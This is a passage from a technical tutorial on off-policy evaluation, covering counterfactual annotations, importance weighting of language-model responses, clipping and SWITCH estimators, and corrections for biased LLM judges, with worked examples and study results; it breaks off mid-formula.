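Adding an annotation to the log as another record can bias the estimate even when the annotation is correct. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows this with a small example. Two contexts are equally common, and each has two actions, up and down. Both actions earn 1 in the first context and 0 in the second, so every policy has a value of 1/2. The old policy always goes up, and the log holds one record from each context. An annotator then correctly states that going down in the first context would also have earned 1.

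With the annotation as a third record, two of the three records come from the first context, and the estimate for a new policy is 2/3. Importance weights don't fix this because they correct how often each action appears within a context, while the annotation has changed how often each context appears.

Tang and Wiens keep the contexts in proportion by splitting each logged record between its real outcome and its annotations. Record $i$ gives a share $v_i(a)$ to each action, and the shares add up to 1. An action with neither a real outcome nor an annotation gets a share of 0. The analyst then works out how much information about each action the enlarged log contains:

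$$\pi_0^+(a\mid x) = \sum_{a'} \pi_0(a'\mid x)\,\bar v(a\mid x,a').$$

Here $\bar v(a\mid x,a')$ is the average share that goes to action $a$ when the logged action was $a'$. Tang and Wiens call $\pi_0^+$ the *augmented behavior policy*, because the enlarged log looks as if a policy with these probabilities had produced it. It replaces the logging policy in the importance weights:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a v_i(a)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x_i)}{\pi_0^+(a\mid x_i)}\,c_i(a),$$

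where $c_i(a)$ is the real reward for the logged action and the annotation for any other.

In the example, the first context's record has its share split equally between going up and going down, so $\pi_0^+$ is 1/2 for both. Suppose the new policy goes down 70% of the time in that context. The weights are $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ for going up and $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ for going down, and the record contributes $0.5\times 0.6 + 0.5\times 1.4 = 1$. The other record contributes 0, so the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value.

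This estimator is unbiased if the annotations are right on average and $\pi_0^+$ is positive for every action the target policy can take. Annotations can therefore provide support for actions that were never logged. Any action with neither outcomes nor annotations still contributes 0 to the estimate, as in ordinary IPS.

The formula becomes very simple when every action has an annotation and all shares are equal. Each record then contributes

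$$\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,r_i + \sum_{a\neq a_i}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,g_i(a),$$

where $g_i(a)$ is the annotation. This is the direct method with the real outcome in place of one prediction. It has no large weights, so annotations can also help when support is complete. In one test by Tang and Wiens, the new policy always took an action that the old one took half the time in one of two contexts. Annotations reduced the standard deviation of a single record's estimate from 1.6 to 0.7. If only some records have annotations, their shares differ and the variance can rise above that of IPS. Tang and Wiens suggest predicting the missing annotations from the existing ones, which may add some bias.

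They also tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment, with 1,000 simulated patients in each dataset. Without annotations, the root mean squared error was 0.113, and the estimated ranking of policies had a correlation of 0.60 with the true ranking. Adding correct annotations as plain records increased the error to 0.128 and reduced the correlation to 0.09. With reweighting, the error was 0.013 and the correlation was 0.995.

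Those last figures depend on ideal annotators. Treatment in the simulator takes several steps, so the annotators had to predict how a patient would do if the new policy made every later decision. When they instead predicted how the patient would do if the old policy continued, which is easier for a clinician to imagine, the error was 0.070. Correcting for this difference reduced it to 0.028.

### Annotations in the reward model or in the correction

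An analyst can use annotations in a doubly robust estimator to fit the reward model, to add data to the weighted correction, or for both. Mandyam and colleagues compare these options in the CANDOR paper. Using annotations only in the reward model gives the ordinary doubly robust estimator, with the reward model fitted to both real outcomes and annotations. The correction contains only real outcomes, so on average it removes the reward model's error for supported actions, including any error that the annotations caused. Mandyam and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased however wrong the annotations are, given full support, known propensities and a reward model fitted to separate records. The proof doesn't cover unsupported actions, where the reward model's error remains and an evaluator most needs annotations.

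The other two versions put annotations in the correction, using the shares and the augmented policy of Tang and Wiens. Both have the same bias, whether or not the reward model also uses annotations:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\Big(1-\frac{\bar v(a\mid x,a)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi_0^+(a\mid x)}\Big)\,b(x,a)\Big].$$

The fraction is the proportion of the information about action $a$ that comes from real outcomes. Little of the annotation bias therefore remains for an action that the log covers well, while all of it remains for an unsupported action. When every action has an annotation and the shares are equal, the factor multiplying $b$ is $1-\pi_0(a\mid x)$.

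The three-reply help desk from the previous section shows the difference. The old policy sent reply B 20% of the time and never sent reply C. The new policy would send each 40% of the time, and its value is 0.58. The judge scores B 0.2 too high and C 0.3 too high. Suppose the log holds true outcomes, the judge annotates every reply the desk didn't send, and the reward model predicts the judge's average score for reply C.

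| Use of annotations | Bias from B | Bias from C | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (IPS) | 0 | −0.24 | 0.34 |
| Reward model only | 0 | +0.12 | 0.70 |
| Correction, or both | +0.064 | +0.12 | 0.764 |

Keeping the annotations out of the correction removes the error for reply B, because the log contains customers' real reactions to it, but leaves the error for reply C unchanged.

For unsupported actions, the reward-model version can be worse than putting the annotations in the correction. Its error is the annotation bias plus any misfit of the reward model, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. With annotations in the correction, the misfit cancels and only the annotation bias remains. An evaluator with accurate annotations, a crude reward model and many unsupported actions might therefore prefer to put the annotations in the correction.

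Annotation bias also makes the correction for supported actions larger and noisier. If the reward model is wrong by $e$ for a single action with target probability $\pi$ and propensity $\pi_0$, the estimate's variance increases by $\pi^2e^2(1/\pi_0-1)/n$. For reply B, with an error of 0.2 and 1,000 records, this adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the desk had sent reply B only once in 1,000 cases, the standard deviation would be 0.08, which equals the bias of $0.4\times 0.2$ that the error would cause without any correction. The correction is therefore not useful when the log is expected to contain only one record of an action.

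### The CANDOR experiments

Treating annotations as ordinary records causes the same problem in a doubly robust estimator. In a simulation with two contexts, Mandyam and colleagues added 100 perfect annotations to 100 real records. The root mean squared error was 0.317, compared with 0.108 without annotations. Nearly all of the larger error was bias.

They then varied the quality of the annotations in two health simulators. In one, a policy decides whether to send a person a reminder to exercise, and the log had 200 records. In the other, a policy chooses among eight combinations of sepsis treatments, and the log had 700 records. Random noise in the annotations made little difference. Bias increased the error of both estimators that used annotations in the correction, roughly in proportion to its size, but hardly affected the estimator that used them only in the reward model. That estimator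 also did well with deliberately poor reward models. In the sepsis simulator, it did almost as well as the best method someone could have chosen if they had known how good the annotations were.

These results provide little evidence about unsupported actions because the published errors are averages over all six logging policies in the sepsis simulator, three of which left between 10% and 30% of the target policy's probability unsupported.

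The last test used hospital records of 652 potassium infusions, with five dose levels. The old policy was how doctors dosed patients without kidney disease, and the new one was how they dosed patients with it. The reward was 1 if a patient's potassium was in the normal range two hours later. OpenAI's o1 predicted what patients' potassium levels would have been after doses they hadn't received. With 100 such annotations, the version that used them only in the reward model had the lowest error of any estimator. Tang and Wiens's method had the highest, which suggests that o1's predictions were biased.

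The direct method with annotations, which has no correction, was nearly as accurate as the best version, so the correction contributed little in this case. Mandyam and colleagues also had to estimate both policies from the records, and wrong propensities bias all of these estimators. The true value came from the patients with kidney disease, so the comparison reflects differences between the two groups of patients as well as their doses.

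### Language models as annotators

Because clinicians' time is expensive, *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye et al., 2025) tested language models as the only annotators. It used hospital records of 1,622 patients who received potassium and 1,187 who received concentrated saline. Five models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read a summary of each patient's condition and a paragraph of medical guidance, then predicted the patient's potassium or sodium level three hours after a dose the patient hadn't received.

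The models predicted potassium or sodium levels instead of scoring the treatments directly. A fixed formula then converted each predicted level into a reward, which is 1 inside the normal range and falls off smoothly outside it. This limits the models' errors to a measurable quantity. On the doses that patients did receive, the predictions scored between 0.79 and 0.89 for potassium and between 0.74 and 0.81 for sodium, where 1 means that every prediction fell in the right clinical category. No one can check the predictions for the other doses this way. Doctors don't choose doses at random, so a model could be accurate for the usual dose and wrong about an unusual one.

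The formula also penalizes abnormal potassium only lightly. A potassium level of 2.5, well below the normal minimum of 3.5, receives a reward of 0.92, while a sodium level of 130, against a minimum of 135, receives only 0.14. Rough predictions of potassium can therefore give accurate rewards, which may be one reason annotations helped more with potassium than with sodium.

To vary the overlap, the researchers split the patients in three ways and used one group as the log and the other as the target. They estimated the target's value with the direct method, fitting a linear regression to the log and the annotations together:

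- Women and men received nearly the same doses. The error was already close to zero, and annotations made little difference.
- In the split by kidney or liver disease the policies differed more, and most models' annotations reduced the error.
- The split between low and high doses left little overlap. Here annotations reduced the root mean squared error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium.

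Improvement stopped at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Combining two models' predictions nearly doubled the number of annotations but gave no further gain. Averaging o1's predictions with o3-mini's was worse than using o1 alone. More annotations reduce random error and fill in missing doses, but they don't remove a model's bias.

Mandyam and colleagues propose a stopping rule based on the entropy of the doses in the enlarged dataset:

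$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\ln \hat p(a),$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of real records and annotations with dose $a$. Entropy is highest when all doses are equally common, at $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for the four potassium doses. It was close to its maximum when the improvement stopped, so an evaluator could stop there without knowing the true value. But entropy measures only how evenly the data cover the doses. It would reach the same maximum if the annotations were badly wrong, so it can indicate when to stop but not whether the annotations were worth using.

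### Spending a budget on annotations

An evaluator may have several sources of annotations, such as an expensive expert and a cheap model. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) work out which annotations to buy. They assume full support and use annotations only in the reward model, so the estimate is unbiased and the annotations affect only its variance.

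Consider one action in one context, with $n_f$ real outcomes of variance $\sigma^2$ in the data for fitting the reward model. The evaluator buys $k$ annotations with bias $b$ and variance $\sigma^2+\Delta$, and the reward model predicts the plain average of outcomes and annotations. If errors for other actions are left aside, this action adds to the variance an amount proportional to

$$\frac{k^2b^2 + (1-\pi_0)\big[n_f\sigma^2 + k(\sigma^2+\Delta)\big]}{(n_f+k)^2}.$$

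The first term grows as annotations gain weight relative to real outcomes, and the second shrinks as the average includes more data. Suppose a reply solves half of all problems, so $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The reply has a propensity of 0.2 and 10 real outcomes, and its annotations are 0.2 too high on average, with no extra noise. The expression is 0.0200 without annotations, falls to its minimum of 0.0175 with three, and returns to 0.0200 with ten. With very many annotations it approaches 0.04, so an evaluator who spent a large budget entirely on this reply would nearly double its contribution to the error.

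The best number of annotations depends on the source. In this example every additional annotation helps if the bias is at most 0.1, while even the first does harm if the bias exceeds 0.47. Xiang and colleagues derive four cases:

| Extra noise $\Delta$ | Bias | Best number of annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Below $\sigma^2$ | Small | As many as possible |
| Below $\sigma^2$ | Large | A limited number |
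| Above $\sigma^2$ | Small | A large batch, or none |
| Above $\sigma^2$ | Large | None |

In the third row, the first few annotations add more noise than they average out, so a trial purchase of only a few could make a useful source look harmful. In that row, "small" means that $b^2$ is below $(1-\pi_0)(\sigma^2+\Delta)/(2n_f)$, a limit that tightens as real outcomes accumulate. Sources with opposite biases can also offset each other. For example, two annotations that are 0.1 too low cancel one that is 0.2 too high.

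The full problem is harder because the errors for different actions in one context interact, and all purchases share a budget. Xiang and colleagues approximate a solution with an algorithm that improves the plan step by step. In a simulated clinic with 100 contexts, five treatments and four sources, the plan reduced the mean squared error by 20.6% compared with no annotations. In another test, built from 6.1 million records of students working on mathematics problems, with three small language models as annotators, the reduction was 10.8%. A simple rule that always bought the annotation with the largest gain per dollar achieved 10.6%, so most of the benefit on the student data didn't depend on the more complex algorithm.

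These reductions are about 11% and 6% in root mean squared error, far below the 83% in the potassium study. The starting estimators differ. Annotations can remove the large bias of a direct method with little overlap, but a doubly robust estimator with full support has no bias to remove.

The plan also requires knowing the bias and noise of every source for every action. When Xiang and colleagues estimated these from pilot data, the reductions were still 19.1% and 8.5%. But the pilot used 20 real outcomes for every action in every context, which comes to 10,000 outcomes in the simulated clinic, ten times as many as in the log used to fit the reward model. An evaluator who could collect that many might do better to use them directly. A pilot run under the old policy also could not collect any outcomes for an unsupported action.

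### Confidence intervals with annotations

A confidence interval computed as if annotations were real outcomes is too narrow, because it leaves out their possible bias. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) builds confidence intervals for estimates that use auxiliary data, such as records from a generative model. For a policy's average value, it combines ideas from the doubly robust estimator with prediction-powered inference, which averages predictions over many cases and corrects them with the errors observed in real outcomes. The interval includes the uncertainty of that correction, so poor auxiliary data make it wider instead of moving it away from the true value.

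This protection depends on observing the errors, but the help desk's log contains no real outcome for reply C. So the evaluator would still have to widen the interval by a limit on the judge's bias for that reply, as in the previous section.

### When a judged reward is better than a gap

Let $\tilde r(x,a)$ be the default reward that an estimator implies for a missing action, such as 0 for IPS. For actions that never appear in the log, the judge's scores give a smaller bias than the default if

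$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi\,b\,\Big| < \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi\,(\tilde r - q)\,\Big|.$$

With one unsupported action in one context, the judge's error must therefore be smaller than the default's. Xiang and colleagues derive the same condition for an action that could have appeared in the log but didn't. Noise makes the requirement stricter. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of one annotation, $k$ annotations reduce the squared error for an unsupported action only if $b^2 + \tau^2/k < (\tilde r - q)^2$. Collecting more annotations reduces the noise but leaves $b$ unchanged, because there are no real outcomes to average with them.

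For reply C, the judge's score is off by 0.3. That is better than IPS, whose default of 0 is off by 0.6, but much worse than self-normalized IPS, whose default is off by only 0.033. If reply C had solved 90% of problems and the judge had scored it correctly, the judge would have been more accurate than self-normalized IPS.

The evaluator doesn't know the true reward, so the choice between the judge and a default value depends on limits on their errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, a default of 0.5 can be wrong by as much as 0.5. A judge known to be within 0.3 of the truth is therefore safer, even though the default may happen to be closer. Without such a limit, the judge isn't guaranteed to be better than a fixed guess. Its accuracy on logged actions is weak evidence of its accuracy on new actions that look different, and weaker still if the new policy takes those actions because the judge scored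 them highly.

A small trial can be enough to estimate the missing rewards when one or two actions account for most of the unsupported mass. If the help desk sent reply C to 25 customers chosen at random, the observed success rate would have a standard error of about 0.10, a third of the judge's error in this example. The evaluator could use that rate in place of the judge's score, or use the 25 outcomes to estimate the judge's error.

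## Reweighting logged responses by their probability

In principle, a log of labeled responses from an old language model could be enough to evaluate a new one without generating or labeling new text. IPS needs only the labels and the importance weights, which can be computed because a language model assigns a probability to any text. But a response has hundreds of tokens, and its weight depends on all of them.

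### The weight of a whole response

A model writes a response $a = (t_1,\dots,t_T)$ one token at a time, so the weight is a product of token ratios:

$$w = \prod_{k=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(t_k\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})}{\pi_0(t_k\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})}.$$

Small differences in token probability compound over a response. If every token of a 200-token response is 5% more probable under the new model, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If every token is 5% less probable, the weight is about 0.00004.

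Most responses contain tokens of both sorts. Suppose that at each of 200 positions the old model gives two tokens equal probability, while the new model gives the first one a probability of 60%. Each token ratio is then 1.2 or 0.8, with an average of 1. The median weight is $0.96^{100}$, or 0.017, which is the weight of a response with 100 tokens of each sort. Only about 7% of the old model's responses have a weight above 1. More than half of the expected total weight comes from the 0.3% of responses whose weights are 56 or more.

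The effective sample size measures how much data remains after weighting:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With full support and a large log, this is about $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. In the example $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is $1.04^{200}$, or about 2,550, so 255,000 logged responses are worth about 100. The table gives the effective sample size as a share of the log for other lengths and other degrees of difference between the models:

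| New model's split between the two tokens | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 99% | 92% | 67% |
| 55/45 | 82% | 14% | 0.005% |
| 60/40 | 46% | 0.04% | practically 0 |

### Rescoring logged text

To get the probabilities, the analyst feeds the prompt and the logged response into the new model and records the probability it assigns to each successive token, without having it generate anything. This is usually called *teacher forcing*. The analyst does the same with the old model unless the system stored the probabilities when it wrote the response.

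The two sets of probabilities have to describe the same process that produced the text, but the scoring software may divide the text into different tokens or format the conversation differently. A hosted model can also return slightly different probabilities on each call, and rounding errors add up over a long response.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the procedure with a clone, the old model run again with the same instructions and a different random seed. Every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26% of the log instead of 100%. For a 200-token response, independent errors of about 8% in each token ratio would be enough to cause this, and they would be hard to notice in any single response.

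Often the analyst can't rescore the logged responses. When Landesberg and Narayan ran their tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer rescoring for their chat models, and Fireworks AI was the only host of open models where they found it reliable. Even there, they dropped 39 of 5,000 prompts because of missing or invalid probabilities.

When the models' probabilities are unavailable, an analyst can train a classifier to tell the new model's responses from the old one's and convert its odds into weights. In the OTROPE paper, Xiang and colleagues did this with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The log came from Koala 13B, an early open model, and the target was GPT-4, which won 75.5% of its comparisons. IPS estimates using the classifier's weights were off by 41 percentage points on average. A more accurate classifier doesn't solve the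 problem, because a classifier that separates the two models well gives nearly every logged response a weight close to zero.

### An average weight close to zero

With full support, the expected weight is 1, but the average in a finite log can be far lower, as it was for the advertising banners. If the responses in the 60/40 example were 1,000 tokens long, most logs of 1,000 responses would have an average weight below 0.01, and a few would contain a response with an enormous weight.

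In most logs, IPS then returns almost zero, as if the responses were missing, and self-normalized IPS returns roughly the average reward of the few responses that happen to have the largest weights.

The doubly robust estimator fares no better. Xiang and colleagues consider a log whose average weight is at most $a$ with probability at least $1-d$. Suppose also that the direct method is off by at least $h$ with the same probability, and that the residuals are positive and at most $C$. The weighted correction is then at most $C$ times the average weight, so with probability at least $1-2d$

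$$\big|\hat V_{\text{DR}} - V(\pi)\big| \ge h - C\,a.$$

When $a$ is small, the correction leaves the direct method's error almost unchanged.

The same assumptions imply that the correction is occasionally far too large. Since the average weight has expectation 1, its mean over the remaining logs must be at least $(1-a)/d$. For example, if $a = 0.01$, $d = 0.05$ and a judge scores every response 0.1 too low, the correction should be 0.1. It does average 0.1 over all possible logs, so the estimator is unbiased. But the correction is at most 0.001 in 95% of logs and averages about 2 in the other 5%.

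Xiang and colleagues checked this in a simulation with lists of five numbers in place of text, 1,000 labeled responses and 200 repetitions. They moved the new policy further and further from the old one. The third column gives the doubly robust estimator's average error, with its standard deviation, and the last column gives the error when the correction uses no weights:

| Distance between policies | Average weight, 95th percentile | Doubly robust error | Error with unweighted correction |
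|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.96 (1.19) | 2.03 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 6.42 (16.30) | 4.01 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 8.23 (5.11) | 5.99 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 9.88 (0.02) | 7.89 |
| 5 | 0.0000 | 11.45 (0.02) | 9.46 |

Weighting helped only at the smallest distance. At the largest distances, the correction was close to zero every time, so the errors hardly varied. The spread of repeated estimates would therefore have been a misleading measure of reliability, because the worst estimates varied least.

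### Clipping, trimming and smoothing

The trouble with large weights is not peculiar to IPS. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, consider problems where contexts rarely repeat and no one has a reliable reward model. They prove that the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is then at least a constant times

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2\sigma^2] + \mathbb{E}[w^2R^2]}{n},$$

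where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance a reward can have and $R$ the largest average reward. IPS and the doubly robust estimator both reach this limit, apart from the constant. Doing better therefore requires either accepting some bias or using outside information about the rewards.

Most remedies replace the weight $w$ with a tamer one, $v$. With judged labels, the bias becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(v-w)\,q\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[v\,b\big].$$

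The first term is the error introduced by changing the weights. The second is the judge bias, averaged with the new weights. Changing $v$ changes how much each response's judge bias counts, but it can't correct the scores themselves.

The three-reply help desk shows the size of both terms. Suppose the old policy sent reply C once in 1,000 cases instead of never, and reply B 19.9% of the time. The new policy still sends A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and its value is 0.58. The weights are 0.25 for A, about 2 for B and 400 for C. The judge scores B 0.2 too high and C 0.3 too high. The table gives the value each method approaches with unlimited data, and the standard deviation with 1,000 true labels:

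| Method | True labels | Judged labels | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Clipping at 10 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Clipping at 10, renormalized | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Trimming at 10 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Trimming at 10, renormalized | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Equal weights | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| SWITCH at 10, judge as reward model | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

*Clipping* lowers every weight above a threshold $\tau$ to $\tau$. With $\tau = 10$, reply C counts 10 times instead of 400, and the estimate loses nearly all of the 0.24 that C contributes. As with missing actions, the sign and size of this bias depend on which outcome the desk records as 0. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights removes that dependence, but the result estimates the value of a different policy, whose probabilities are proportional to the smaller of $\pi$ and $\tau\pi_0$. With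 many contexts, this division also gives less influence to those where clipping removes more weight.

*Trimming* drops the records whose weights exceed the threshold, which turns rare actions into unsupported ones. After renormalization, the estimate describes the new policy only where it overlaps with the old one. In this example, the estimate happens to be close to the true value, as it was when reply C was missing altogether. An analyst can instead drop every prompt on which the models overlap badly, but the estimate then applies only to the remaining, easier prompts.

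*Smoothing* replaces each weight with an average over similar records. Landesberg and Narayan sort the records by judge score and fit two curves to the weights, one that never falls as the score rises and one that never rises. They then mix these curves, optionally with a constant weight of 1, to minimize the variance of the estimate. If the expected reward depends only on the judge's score, the ideal weight is the ratio of how often the two models receive that score, and smoothing adds no bias as long as this ratio only rises or only falls as the score increases. Otherwise it adds bias. Minimizing variance also favors nearly equal weights, and fully equal weights give the old policy's value, 0.66 in the table.

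### Switching to the reward model

The *SWITCH* estimator of Wang and colleagues also drops the large weights, but it fills the gap with a reward model:

$$\hat V_{\text{SWITCH}} = \frac1n\sum_{i:\,w_i\le\tau} w_i r_i + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sum_{a:\,w(x_i,a)>\tau}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

With $\tau = 0$ this is the direct method, and with a very high $\tau$ it is IPS. Trimming is the special case in which the reward model predicts 0. A variant called SWITCH-DR uses the doubly robust estimator instead of IPS for the actions with small weights.

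In the error bound that Wang and colleagues prove, the variance terms shrink as the log grows. The last term doesn't. It is the squared average error of the reward model over the actions with large weights:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{a:\,w(x,a)>\tau}\pi(a\mid x)\,\big(\hat q(x,a)-q(x,a)\big)\Big)^2.$$

If a judge serves as the reward model, the error in this expression is the judge bias. SWITCH therefore reduces variance but adds judge bias on the responses that the old model rarely wrote. At the help desk, this bias is $0.4\times 0.3 = 0.12$. With 1,000 true labels, the tradeoff is worthwhile because IPS has a standard deviation of 0.31. With more than about 6,700 labels, IPS has the smaller error.

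Wang and colleagues choose the threshold by minimizing the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound assumes that the reward model could be wrong by the full range of rewards. For reply C the bound is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, which exceeds the IPS variance of 0.096, so an analyst who knew that variance would stay with IPS. If the analyst could limit the judge's error to 0.3, the bound would fall to 0.014 and the rule would select SWITCH.

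The rule can fail when important actions are very rare, because it can't account for a large weight that never appears in the log. In 37% of logs with 1,000 records, no customer received reply C. The estimated variance of IPS is then tiny, so the rule selects IPS, and the estimate is about 0.34.

Wang and colleagues tested SWITCH on ten classification datasets, with and without noise in the rewards. SWITCH-DR had smaller errors than IPS, clipping, trimming, the direct method and the ordinary doubly robust estimator on most datasets, and its advantage grew when the rewards were noisy. The experiments used a limited set of labels as actions. The noise was random, so the results don't show how the method performs with a biased judge.

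For text, summing over all responses with large weights is infeasible. An evaluator would have to draw fresh responses from the new model, compute their probabilities under both models, and use the judge's rewards for those whose weights exceed the threshold. In the 60/40 example with a threshold of 10, the judge would supply the rewards for 74% of the new model's 200-token responses and more than 99% of its 1,000-token responses, which would make SWITCH the direct method with a few logged labels added.

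### A benchmark with five policies

Landesberg and Narayan compared 13 estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The policy that produced the logged responses was Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions. The other four policies were a clone of it, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing answers. GPT-5's scores, from 0 to 100, were the reference labels, and GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, was the judge. Each estimator used the judge's scores for all of its responses and GPT-5's scores for between 5% and 100% of them. The researchers varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and repeated each setting 50 times.

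Apart from the clone, the new policies had almost no effective sample size before smoothing:

| Policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% |

A share of 0.4% to 0.7% means each estimate rested on the equivalent of about 20 to 35 responses. Self-normalized IPS with raw weights ordered 38% of policy pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but IPS with smoothed weights still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly and picked the best of the five policies 19% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan had expected smoothing to make the weighted estimates usable.

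This is probably because nearly equal weights give every policy an estimate close to the old model's average reward. When the weights average 1, the weighted and plain averages differ by the covariance of weights and rewards, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. At an effective sample size of 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.22. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate is within 0.044 of the old model's average for any new model.

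The estimation errors fit this explanation. With the unhelpful policy left out, smoothing reduced the root mean squared error of the weighted estimates from 0.160 to 0.025. An estimator that always returned the old model's average would also have small errors when the policies have similar values, and it could not rank them either. A high effective sample size after smoothing therefore doesn't show that the weights still describe the new model.

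Weights added little to the doubly robust estimator either. It ordered 78% of pairs correctly with raw weights and 91% with smoothed weights. Its best version reached 94.1%, slightly below the 94.4% of the best direct method, which scored fresh responses and used no weights. Smoothing helped mainly by making the weighted correction less harmful.

### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure of weighting with a lower bound on the standard error. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of prompts and responses typical of the new model. The new model's responses fall in it with probability $\alpha$, and the old model's with probability $\beta$. Then

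$$\text{standard error} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_{\mathcal T}}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\mathcal T}$ is the smallest label standard deviation of any single response in $\mathcal{T}$, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the weights are distributed within $\mathcal{T}$. The middle factor arises because only about $\beta n$ logged responses lie in $\mathcal{T}$, and they represent a share $\alpha$ of the new model's responses. Their average weight must therefore be $\alpha/\beta$, which multiplies the noise in their labels. The bound is zero if the grader always gives the same text the same score, although the weights still cause variance in that case.

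To estimate $\beta$, Landesberg and Narayan compute how improbable each response is per token under the new model. They set a cutoff that 90% of the new model's own responses meet, so $\alpha$ is 0.9, and count the share of logged responses that meet it. They call this share target-typicality coverage and advise against weighting when it is below 70%, a threshold they chose for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 prompts. The check needs token probabilities from the new model, so it has the same practical obstacles as rescoring.

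| Policy | Coverage | Factor by which the bound raises the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Different instructions | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Low coverage alone can't account for these factors, because $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ is only 2.1 even with $\beta = 0.19$, the lowest value in the table. The rest must come from uneven weights within the typical set, so an evaluator who looked only at coverage would miss most of the problem. Of the three policies that failed the check, the one with the largest factor has the best coverage.

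The bound also applies only to estimators that use the true weights. Estimators that use smoothed weights can have a much smaller standard error because they estimate a different quantity. The bound therefore explains why raw weights fail, but the pull toward the old model's average better explains why smoothed weights do.

Landesberg and Narayan can't tell how much of the failure came from rescoring errors. If poor overlap were the only problem, the clone's effective sample size would have been close to 100%. But accurate rescoring would not have made the method work for long responses, because coverage falls exponentially with length, as they prove.

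### Where weighting can work

Landesberg and Narayan expect weighting to remain useful for short outputs, choices among tools, and models that are nearly identical. The table of token splits shows the effect of length. A 60/40 split leaves 46% of the log after 20 tokens and 0.04% after 200. A one-word classification or a choice among ten search tools is closer to the help desk's problem than to an essay, and the system can record the probability of each choice at the time. If two systems differ only in how they choose a tool, all the other token ratios are 1 and don't affect the weight.

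Nearly identical models have good overlap even on long responses, but the difference in their expected reward is probably small, and rescoring errors can be larger than that difference. Before trusting the weights for any other model, an analyst can run the clone test, which means rescoring the log with the old model as its own target and checking how far the weights differ from 1.

In an early study, Bhargava and colleagues made the problem manageable by restricting the set of possible responses. They tested their estimators on 500 prompts with seven existing responses each, and evaluated models by how often the model's top-ranked response was the one people preferred. They computed each response's probability under two small models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1 over the seven. Phi-3 was the logging policy, and the target policies ranged in steps from Phi-3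 to Llama 3.

They also made the weights less extreme by weighting each set of responses instead of each ordered list. This works because people's preferences depend on which responses they see but not on the order in which the model ranked them. Seven responses have 5,040 possible orders but form only one set, so when people rank all seven, every weight is 1. For shorter lists the weights still vary, but less than before.

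Plain IPS had the largest errors at every list length. The set-based version did best for lists of more than two responses. For lists of two, the direct method did well. People were nearly evenly split between the best two responses to most prompts, so a constant prediction of 0.5 was close to correct and the weights only added variance.

This experiment has full support because of the rescaling. The estimate measures how well Llama 3's preferences among seven given texts match people's, but Llama 3 would seldom write any of those texts itself. This kind of evaluation is right for a system that picks from a fixed list of replies, but it leaves out almost everything that a model writing its own replies would produce.

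## Scoring fresh responses with a corrected judge

An evaluator who can run the new model can score its responses directly, without using importance weights to reweight the old model's responses. But the reference labels still cover only the old model's responses, so the evaluator knows the judge's errors only on those. The missing-action problem now affects the labels instead of the responses. If the new model writes in a way the old one never did, the evaluator has no labels for measuring the judge's errors on that kind of writing.

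### Correcting with the old model's labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the judge's scores on many responses and adds the average residual from a smaller labeled set. With $N$ fresh responses $\tilde a_j$ from the new model and $n$ labeled responses from the old one, the estimate is

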